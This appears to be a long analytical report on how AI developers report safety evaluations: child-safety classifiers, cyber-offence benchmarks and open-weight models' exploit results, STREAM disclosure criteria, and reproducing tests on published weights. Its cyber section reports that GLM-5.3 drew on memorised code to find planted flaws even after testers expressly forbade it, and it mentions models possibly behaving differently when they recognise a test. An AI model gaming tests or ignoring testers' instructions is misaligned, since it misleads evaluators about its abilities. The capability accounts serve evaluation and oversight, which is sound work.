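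The figures in the press coverage are less informative than the recall figures in the card. OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. These are nearly the same finding, because if 52 flags now catch what 100 used to, each flag is 100/52, or 1.9 times, as likely to be right. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as previously unknown CSAM in a test on images from real use. That figure also measures precision, and a tool could reach it while missing most of the abuse.

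Rodriguez and colleagues still see weaknesses. US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so they are a poor way to identify which visual features cause the errors. The gap matters in practice only to the extent that the test images resemble those that investigators and platforms encounter. OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, the field has no common standards, and a classifier trained on the British police database might behave quite differently. An outsider can't settle these points by rerunning the test, because NCMEC controls the images. Another vetted organisation could run the classifier on its own lawful collection to see whether the gap reappears.

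Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* blames the earlier lack of such cards on a very concentrated market, in which suppliers had little need to compete on openness. The law was evidently not the reason, since OpenAI published error rates and breakdowns without publishing any illegal images. A developer of an open-weight language model could do the same for its refusal tests.

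In April 2024, companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Stability AI signed the "Safety by Design" commitments organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people who work on responsible technology. They agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data, to test during development whether models can produce it, and to include a child-safety section in the information they publish about their models.

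The commitments are broader than OpenAI's classifier card because they apply to the models that generate text and images, but they require much less evidence. A signatory can describe the steps it took without giving an error rate, a number of prompts or the name of an outside tester, and it faces no legal penalty for breaking the commitments. Meta's paragraph for Llama 4 arguably satisfies the promise of a child-safety section, but Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, published more than two years after the company signed, has no such section.

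## Tests of autonomous cyber-offence

Outsiders can check claims about cyber-offence more easily than most other safety claims, as long as the developer discloses what the model had to do and under what conditions. Several of the best-known tests are public. Testers also face few of the legal barriers that surround testing image generators, because they can attack their own computers.

### From quiz questions to simulated networks

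The table lists the main kinds of test, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Kind of test | Example | What counts as success | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | WMDP, cyber section | Choosing the right answer out of four | Anyone |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Cybench | Finding a hidden piece of text | Anyone |
| Known flaws in real software | CyberGym | Crashing the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one | Anyone |
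| Simulated networks | The Last Ones; CyScenarioBench | Completing the steps of an attack, or reaching its final goal | Only their owners: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular |

Knowledge questions are the least informative test of autonomous cyber-offence. Muse Spark, for example, scored high on WMDP's cyber section but failed all of Irregular's end-to-end attack tests.

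In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the organisers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and submit the text. A computer can mark the answer, so scoring doesn't depend on human judgement. But the puzzles are small, and the model knows that each one has a solution, which an attacker can't assume about real software. Human competitors have also published solutions to many of them, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

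CyberGym, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, uses 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it, which usually just crashes the program. An attacker needs an exploit, which uses the flaw to take control or steal data. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests this harder skill. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it uses 41 flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, and tracks how far a model gets towards a full exploit. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.AI's own figures for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, which are 77.2% on CyberGym and 24.4% on ExploitBench. A model card that gives only a CyberGym score can therefore make a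 model look much more capable of producing a working attack than it is.

Simulated networks test whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports the average number of steps completed, so a model gets credit for partial progress. The network has no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alerts, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

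"Autonomous" means that, once the testers have set a goal, the model chooses and carries out its own actions through a scaffold, without human help, until it succeeds or runs out of time or money. People still choose the target and supply the tools beforehand, and on AISI's networks the model starts with initial access.

Some tests are almost autonomous. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes one in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, built an exploit from two publicly known flaws. The model worked for eight hours, at a cost of $20.40, and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. A developer reporting such a result should mention those 20 minutes, because an expert can get a stuck model working again with one sentence.

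### Meta's tests of Llama 3

Meta published an early and unusually detailed set of cyber tests on an open-weight model in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024). The human uplift study had 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half experts in offensive security and half novices. Each person attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

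Everyone worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved through practice. Groups of 31 are also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The study is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 didn't greatly improve anyone's hacking ability, but it can't rule out a smaller, useful improvement.

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. The model had to scout a simulated network, find a weakness in a Windows machine, break in, and keep control. Meta ran the test 20 times with Llama 3 70B and 23 times with the 405B model. Both were good at finding the services running on the machine and moderately good at spotting weaknesses, but neither broke in.

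Even 23 failures leave some doubt about the true success rate. If the 405B model had a 12% chance of succeeding on each run, it would still fail all 23 runs about 5% of the time. The lack of any success suggests that the real chance was much lower, at least with the scaffold Meta used.

### Open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by finding the closed model that performed about as well as each open one and comparing their release dates.

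AISI used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight would normally require someone with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

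On The Last Ones, AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at hacking. The headline range therefore describes GLM-5.2 well but makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look more capable of long attacks than it was. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

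Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open model GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before the jump, which put it only a few months behind. AISI warns that GLM-5.2's result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

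Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two weeks before it planned to release the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Estimates of how far the model trails closed models vary. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its figure on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts the gap at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

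Researchers at Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on current software. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the repaired code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

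Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and the construction of a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but each new attack would then be cheap. To attack the most recent versions, the model had to combine the published repairs with a separate, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

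The same approach failed against Chrome, where the researchers also spent about $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. A developer could have truthfully reported either that GLM-5.3 failed or that it had a perfect record, depending on whether they tested only Chrome or only Firefox.

GLM-5.3 does less well on whole attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The closed model GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

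### Why one model gets different scores

Z.AI reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, the model produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. The two figures are compatible because ExploitBench tracks progress through several stages, and Anthropic counted only attempts that reached the final one. By that count, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

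The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model with a 10% chance per attempt and ten attempts,

pass@10 = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349 ≈ 0.65

So one developer could report 10% and another 65% for the same model on the same task. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI scores a test of 41 tasks, apparently ExploitBench, in two ways. It calculates an average over three rounds and a "coverage" result, which credits the model with anything it achieved in any round.

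The formula can mislead when it uses an average success rate across many tasks. Anthropic's 410 attempts averaged ten for each of the 41 flaws. If all the flaws were equally hard, a 12% success rate would mean that GLM-5.3 could exploit about 73% of them within ten attempts. But its 50 successes could also have come from exploiting five flaws every time and the other 36 never, and then ten attempts would still exploit only 12% of the flaws. Readers therefore need both the average and the number of flaws exploited at least once.

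Which figure matters depends on the attack. Someone building an exploit on their own computer can fail nine times at no risk, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The success rate on the first attempt matters more inside a company's network, where a single failure may get the attacker caught.

Models also perform better when allowed longer attempts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that expressed a model's ability as a time horizon, based on how long its tasks would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its budget from two million tokens to ten million. A larger budget doesn't necessarily change how models compare. When AISI repeated its narrow tests with 50 million tokens per task, each open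 model still matched the same closed ones.

Price differences complicate any comparison based on equal budgets. A full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek sometimes fails by chance, but would add almost nothing if it lacks a necessary skill.

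The scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, says in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest differences in his company's tests came from adding a decent scaffold, which directs the model to the parts of a program an attacker could reach. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* also found that a good scaffold closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Claude Opus in finding bugs. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

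*How far behind are open models?* raises the possibility that some hosting companies serve degraded versions of open-weight models, which would lower their test scores. Testers can avoid this by running the published weights on their own hardware.

Tools and internet access can inflate a model's score, since a model that can search the web may find a published solution. Z.AI therefore limited the model to a list of approved sites in its 41-task test. A model without internet access can still use what it remembers from training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on remembered code, which can reveal a planted change when compared with the test code. In separate tests Irregular expressly forbade this, but the model repeatedly did it anyway. Remembering code doesn't make a model less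 useful to a real attacker, but it can make the model look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than it is.

### What a checkable cyber rating needs

Meta's conclusion that Llama 4 doesn't plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes comes with none of these details. To let outsiders check a cyber conclusion, a developer has to state in the card:

- which weights it tested, and whether they refused any tasks,
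- which version of which test it used, and whether partial progress counted as success,
- the scaffold, tools and internet access, preferably with the scaffold's code,
- the limit on tokens or time, the number of attempts, and how it combined them,
- any human help, and any defences on the target,
- what result would have led to a higher rating.

The last item is easy to overlook. If a developer writes that a model completed three of 13 attacks and rates the risk moderate, readers can't judge the rating without knowing whether a fourth completed attack would have changed it. When a developer infers a rating from another model, as with Muse Glimmer's cyber risk rating, readers need the same details about that other model.

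Even a well-documented rating can go out of date while the weights stay the same. If a new scaffold raises a model's chance of success from 1% to 10% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from about 10% to 65%. Long attacks can be even more sensitive to such improvements, because every step has to work. A model that completes each of 32 steps with 90% reliability finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time, but at 98% reliability it finishes 52% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but they show how a model's success rate could rise sharply without a dramatic improvement in any single skill.

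Further training can also change a rating. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. The ExploitBench score more than doubled between the June and August releases. Anyone with enough money and expertise could have tried the same thing with the published GLM-5.2 weights, though most people who download a model have far less of both than Z.AI.

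Comparisons with other models go out of date even faster. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Dennison said "nothing open-weight is close to" Mythos's ability to generate working exploits. By the end of September, GLM-5.3 had come within six successes of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in Anthropic's own tests. A developer who had cited the gap in June to justify a low rating would have needed a different justification by the autumn.

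## What a report must disclose for a reader to judge a result

Guidance on what to disclose is more developed for chemistry and biology tests than for cyber tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about its chemistry and biology tests, with a scoring system that outsiders can use to grade the disclosure. It covers question-based tests such as WMDP and the VCT, but not human uplift studies or red teaming.

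### The STREAM criteria

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability the test concerns; the scores that would indicate danger or its absence; an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, answer format and scoring rule; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what marked the answers, and how reliably |
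| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards switched on; the prompts, tools, attempts and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did, who they were and how they worked; or why there is no human comparison, and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; a forecast; the time for review before release; any disagreements |

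Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report gets one point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and zero otherwise. For the criterion on the version tested, for example, the minimum is to identify that version, state whether it matches the released model and describe its safeguards. A developer who tested only an earlier version must also estimate how that version's capability differs from the released model's. OpenAI's remark that its near-final gpt-oss checkpoint was similar in capability to the final model would count as such an estimate.

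Graders apply the first five categories to each test and the last category once to the whole report. Some criteria are alternatives, so no test needs to meet all 28.

The requirement for uncertainty can change how a reader sees a table of scores. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Muse Glimmer scored 52.3% on the 100 questions of the HPCT, which gives a confidence interval of about 42% to 62%. The five other models compared with it earlier all scored within that range, though a question-by-question comparison could separate them better because they answered the same questions. Readers also need to know the number of runs. A single run through 100 all-or-nothing questions can't produce 52.3%, so Meta must have averaged several runs or left some questions out.

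Every developer must predict how much better the model might perform as people find new ways to use it, normally over the next three to six months. For an open-weight model, the developer must also look 12 to 24 months ahead.

McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place, so graders count only what appears in the developer's report. A developer that leaves out the human score on the VCT gets no credit for it, even though SecureBio published the score elsewhere.

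STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough account of a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues also consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any applicable criterion, which seems too strict. A report loses one point for not identifying the model version, which makes a score much harder to check, and loses the same for omitting a forecast about the next model, which makes it no harder. The individual grades are therefore more useful than the total.

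### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on three hosted models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the grades describe normal practice at the time rather than a failure to follow it.

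For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, and then all three settled any differences. Only one person made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some grades.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. When the researchers took the best grade any report achieved on each criterion, the reports together at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. A company could therefore improve its reports considerably by copying its competitors.

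No report met the other seven. The most notable omissions were example questions, full elicitation details, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion about the model's capabilities.

Readers can miss an improvement between models when a report omits a detail about the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the VCT, in which the model picked one right answer. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which a model must find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated the format it used, but readers had no way to know that the easier format might conceal the improvement.

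The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed modest progress between versions. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The VCT comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder form of the test than the model did.

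These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and many open-weight model cards disclose far less. The Llama 4 card, for instance, contains nothing that a grader could assess under the first five categories.

### What secrecy can justify

A published test can contain an information hazard, meaning knowledge that helps someone to do harm, or an attention hazard, which alerts people to a dangerous possibility they might have overlooked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, which develop advanced AI. It sorts the details of a biological test into three tiers:

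- **Public:** the research question, general method, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations.
- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers: full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and the techniques used to increase a model's ability.
- **Private:** specific ways to exploit a model, training data that improves its biological ability, and private question sets.

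The disclosure tiers can change depending on the results. A developer might normally name the model it tested, for example, but withhold the name if the test uncovered a serious weakness.

About seven of STREAM's 28 criteria could help an attacker if a developer answered them without redaction. A full threat model might reveal a promising route, and an example question could contain hazardous information. The two criteria on grading instructions could reveal what a good answer contains. The remaining three, on elicitation, attempts to get around safeguards and comparisons of test conditions, could show someone how to get more out of the model.

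The other 21 are hard to misuse. Knowing that a test had 200 questions, that three people marked each answer or that the safety team had two weeks to study the results doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Scores are less clear-cut, because an attacker could use them to choose which model to download. But developers already publish such comparisons, and anyone can run the public tests on open weights.

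Secrecy explains only some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. It could explain why developers left out example questions, although they could have redacted the sensitive parts. It doesn't explain why they didn't say which results would have changed their conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that some developers prefer an overall judgement to fixed rules, but a developer could still publish an indicative list of worrying results without promising to follow it mechanically.

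The two schemes conflict mainly over elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want a detailed public account of it, whereas the Frontier Model Forum reserves the details for trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts want them published. Separating ordinary settings from special techniques would resolve much of this conflict. Outsiders need the number of attempts, the token limit and the list of tools to repeat the test, and these details give an attacker almost no help. The case for secrecy is stronger for a prompt that reliably draws out dangerous answers.

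The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. This argument applies to ratings such as "moderate or lower" in open-weight model cards. If the developer is right about the model, an account of the testing should be fairly safe to publish.

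### Review by people who can see the evidence

Under STREAM, a developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, sees it and makes a statement that appears in the report. Under the Forum's middle tier, trusted parties also receive the evidence, but nobody has to tell the public what those parties thought of it.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish everything needed to repeat a test unless publication created a real risk. In that case, a confidential panel of five to seven experts would examine the material and publish a 200- to 500-word statement on whether it supported the claim.

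If authors couldn't show the evidence even to a panel, they would have to weaken the claim. They could mention the result as background, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of an invented paper about a model tested on 2,400 CBRN prompts. A review panel accepts that the model stayed below the threshold, but adds three caveats. The automatic judge disagreed with most human markers on about 8% of a sample, the model was tested without a scaffold, and nobody checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. Readers of the panel's statement don't see the prompts, but they learn that the result doesn't cover a model working with tools over many steps.

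The proposal would cover few safety claims at first, because the trial would take at most five papers per conference and model cards don't go through NeurIPS. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the developers would be harder than finding time for the panel's work, which is estimated at only 40 to 60 hours per paper.

Readers can apply the rule about weaker claims without waiting for a panel. Meta names no outsider who saw Muse Glimmer's unpublished results on the 44 attacker tasks, so those results can't support the rating of "moderate or lower". The rating has to rest on the six tests with published scores.

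### Where the model came from

The STREAM criteria cover tests and include little about a model's origins. Chae and colleagues put origins first in their safety card template for open-weight models. The developer lists the earlier models that influenced the new one, how they influenced it (for example, through distillation or synthetic data), and whether the new model took its abilities, its refusals or both from them. Such an entry for Muse Glimmer would help readers judge its cyber rating, which Meta inferred from Muse Spark's.

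The template also lets a developer mark several risks as "not tested", so readers don't have to guess what a blank section means. A separate section lists what nobody has evaluated. The developer must state that the safety findings apply only to this release and this checkpoint, and should record how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards.

The template is much weaker on the tests themselves. It makes numerical benchmarks optional and has no entry for CBRN weapons. For cyber-offence, it offers little more than a choice of "resists", "vulnerable" or "not tested" for malicious code requests. The child-safety part consists of tick-boxes, such as one for refusing content that sexualises minors, so a developer could complete it without giving any numbers. A developer would need to combine the safety card with something like STREAM.

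The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses a simpler scoring system, with one point or none for each item. The 2025 index's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta 7 of the first 27 points, which cover the data and computing power used to build Llama 4. Meta disclosed that training took 7.38 million hours of processor time, but scored zero for computing power because the index requires the total number of operations.

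Two of Meta's other zero scores are relevant to child safety. Stanford CRFM found no description of how Meta processed its training data, and CRFM's example of a good answer includes the removal of CSAM images. It also found no outside party with direct access to the data. An audit of the filtering would require that access.

Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 index, and that no major developer adequately disclosed whether its training data overlapped with its tests. Overlap can inflate a capability score, but on a refusal test it can make a model look safer than it is, because the model has learned to decline the test prompts but not similar ones.

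### Muse Glimmer against the STREAM criteria

The table applies some of the main STREAM criteria to the chemical and biological part of Muse Glimmer's card, together with the Muse Spark report, where Meta directs readers for its methods. The grades are our own interpretation, not assessments by Meta or the makers of STREAM.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that would indicate danger | Partly met | Meta sets marks of 50% and 70% for its 44 tasks, but says scores on tests such as WMDP are hard to interpret |
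| Number of questions | Met | Meta gives the size of its tests, such as 44 attacker tasks |
| Scoring rule | Partly met | Meta explains that models could abstain on ProtocolQA, but not how many questions they attempted |
| Identity of the automatic grader | Absent | Meta calls it only "OSS Model A" |
| Check on the automatic grader | Absent | Meta reports no comparison with human marks |
| Version tested | Absent | Meta doesn't make clear whether it tested compressed weights, or a version without safety training |
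| Elicitation | Partly met | Meta gives some settings, such as up to ten answers per task and no tools, but for its tests of Muse Spark |
| Results | Met for six tests, absent for the 44 tasks | Meta gives percentages for the six tests and only an overall rating for the tasks |
| Comparison | Partly met | Meta includes a stronger model, Kimi K3, but doesn't show that Kimi K3 is a safe standard |
| Conclusion tied to evidence | Partly met | Meta explains its rating, but without the result that bears on it most directly |
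| Disagreements | Partly met | Meta describes disputes among experts over the 44 tasks, but from its work on Muse Spark |

These grades are generous, because STREAM's single-document rule would exclude anything that appears only in the Muse Spark report. The developer of a small model can reasonably refer to an earlier account of the same tests, but the reader then has to guess which details carried over.

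Meta could raise several grades by adding a few sentences that wouldn't help an attacker, starting with one that states which version of Glimmer it tested.

Whether to name OSS Model A is a harder question, because this open-weight model almost matched Muse Spark on the attacker tasks and naming it would point attackers to it. The Forum warns against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, but also favours naming a model that is already public, so that security experts can work on the problem. If Meta prefers to keep the name secret, it could give the name to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

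### Changes for cyber-offence and child safety

McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, and some of its criteria already mention scaffolds and multi-step tasks. They don't discuss child safety, which would need larger changes.

| STREAM item | Cyber-offence | Child safety |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Add whether the model starts with access and whether anyone defends the target | State whether the test concerns sexual exploitation or child users, and the type of output |
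| Example question and answer | Keep, but withhold unpatched flaws | Describe the answer where possessing it could be illegal |
| Grading | Replace human marking with a success condition that software can check, and state whether partial progress counts | Add how many harmful answers the grader misses and how many acceptable ones it flags |
| Results | Give the success rate per attempt and the number of tasks solved at least once | Give the share of harmful requests answered and of harmless ones refused |
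| Human comparison | Use the time an expert needs | Use other models, since an expert's score would mean little |
| Independent statement | Keep | Require a body that may lawfully hold the material |

The criterion on which scores would rule out danger needs the most rethinking for child safety. In biology, a model's failure on an easy test can help rule out danger. But producing prohibited text mostly requires fluent writing, so an equivalent test could rule out danger for almost no useful language model. The developer would instead have to state how often it is prepared to let the released model produce such text.

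The number of test prompts limits what the developer can claim. If a model gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true failure rate is roughly 3/n. A perfect result on 200 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, a developer would need no failures on about 3,000 prompts, and the prompts would have to resemble what offenders ask.

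## Repeating the tests on the published weights

Outside testers can run the same open-weight model on their own computers for as long as they like. They don't have to trust the company about which version is answering them, as they would with a hosted model, and the company can't withdraw that version. But they can repeat only the tests they have access to. Of the seven chemical and biological evaluations in Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, anyone can repeat three (the two WMDP sections and ProtocolQA). Groups that SecureBio approves can repeat another three. Nobody outside Meta and its partners can repeat the 44 attacker tasks.

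A fair repeat of a test also has to match the developer's conditions, because a small mistake in the set-up can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

### The same files

A model's name doesn't identify its weights precisely enough. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public material on Meta's models, advises anyone reporting a result to name the specific set of files and, ideally, the revision. It lists two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 4 Maverick, one with 16-bit weights and one compressed to 8 bits. Meta's published benchmark scores come from 16-bit models.

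The most reliable way to identify a version of the weights is to record a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If a developer publishes the hash of the files it tested, an outsider can check within minutes whether they have the same files. If it doesn't, outsiders can still publish hashes of the files they tested, so that later testers can at least repeat the outsiders' work.

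The record should also cover the small files that control how the model receives text. On its Hugging Face page for Muse Glimmer, Meta tells early users to download the model again because the first files contained a faulty chat template. A chat template is the fixed formatting that software puts around each message to mark whether the words are the user's or the model's. With the faulty template, a tester who asked Glimmer for low reasoning might also have sent it an instruction to reason at a high level.

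A repeat test also has to use the same numerical precision as the original. Compressing the weights can lower a model's scores, and although Meta reports a small average loss for Glimmer, the loss on a single test could be larger. Meta doesn't make clear which version it used for the hazard tests, so an outsider should run the full-precision weights and, if possible, a compressed version too.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example to follow when repeating tests on published weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It chose an 8-bit version because Z.AI appeared to serve that version to users. It then checked its set-up by reproducing two scores Z.AI had published, one on a mathematics competition and one on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions.

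The same check would work for a hazard test such as WMDP. An outsider could first try to reproduce Glimmer's published 83.5% on GPQA Diamond. If that score matches but the WMDP score doesn't, a general fault in the set-up is less likely to explain the mismatch.

### The same settings

Even the wording around a question can affect a model's score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics, with instructions to give an explanation, a final answer and a level of confidence. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

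Other settings control how each token is chosen. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while top-p and top-k restrict the choice to the most probable ones. For Glimmer, Meta recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, investigated reports of strange benchmark scores and found that wrong settings of this kind explained a significant portion of them.

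Glimmer also has four levels of reasoning strength. Meta labels its general benchmark scores "High Reasoning" but gives no level for the chemical and biological scores. High is the default, so it is the sensible guess for those scores.

The easiest setting to get wrong is the context length, which limits how much text the model can read and write while it works on a question. Glimmer reasons at length before it answers. If it reaches the limit first, it gives no answer, and the software reports no error. Meta warns on the download page that in an evaluation this "silently reads as a wrong answer".

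The mistake is easy to make because the server software divides the context among simultaneous requests. Meta's example command sets a total of 131,072 tokens and allows four requests at once, which leaves 32,768 tokens for each. For evaluations, Meta advises multiplying the total by four so that every request gets the full 131,072. If a model would answer half the questions correctly but runs out of context on a tenth of them, regardless of difficulty, its score falls from 50% to 45%, and the log does not record the cause. A careful tester therefore counts unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

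Most set-up faults, including this one, make a model look safer on a hazard test, because a bad template or heavy compression rarely makes a model more capable. An outsider whose capability score is lower than the developer's should suspect their own set-up first. A clearly higher score is more serious, because it suggests that the developer failed to bring out the model's full ability.

### The same weights on different hosts

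Many outsiders can't run a large model themselves, so they pay a hosting company to do it. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested how much the choice of host affects a model's scores. It gave gpt-oss-120b the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times on each host, requesting high reasoning effort each time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the median scores before and after some hosts made repairs.

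| Host | First results | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
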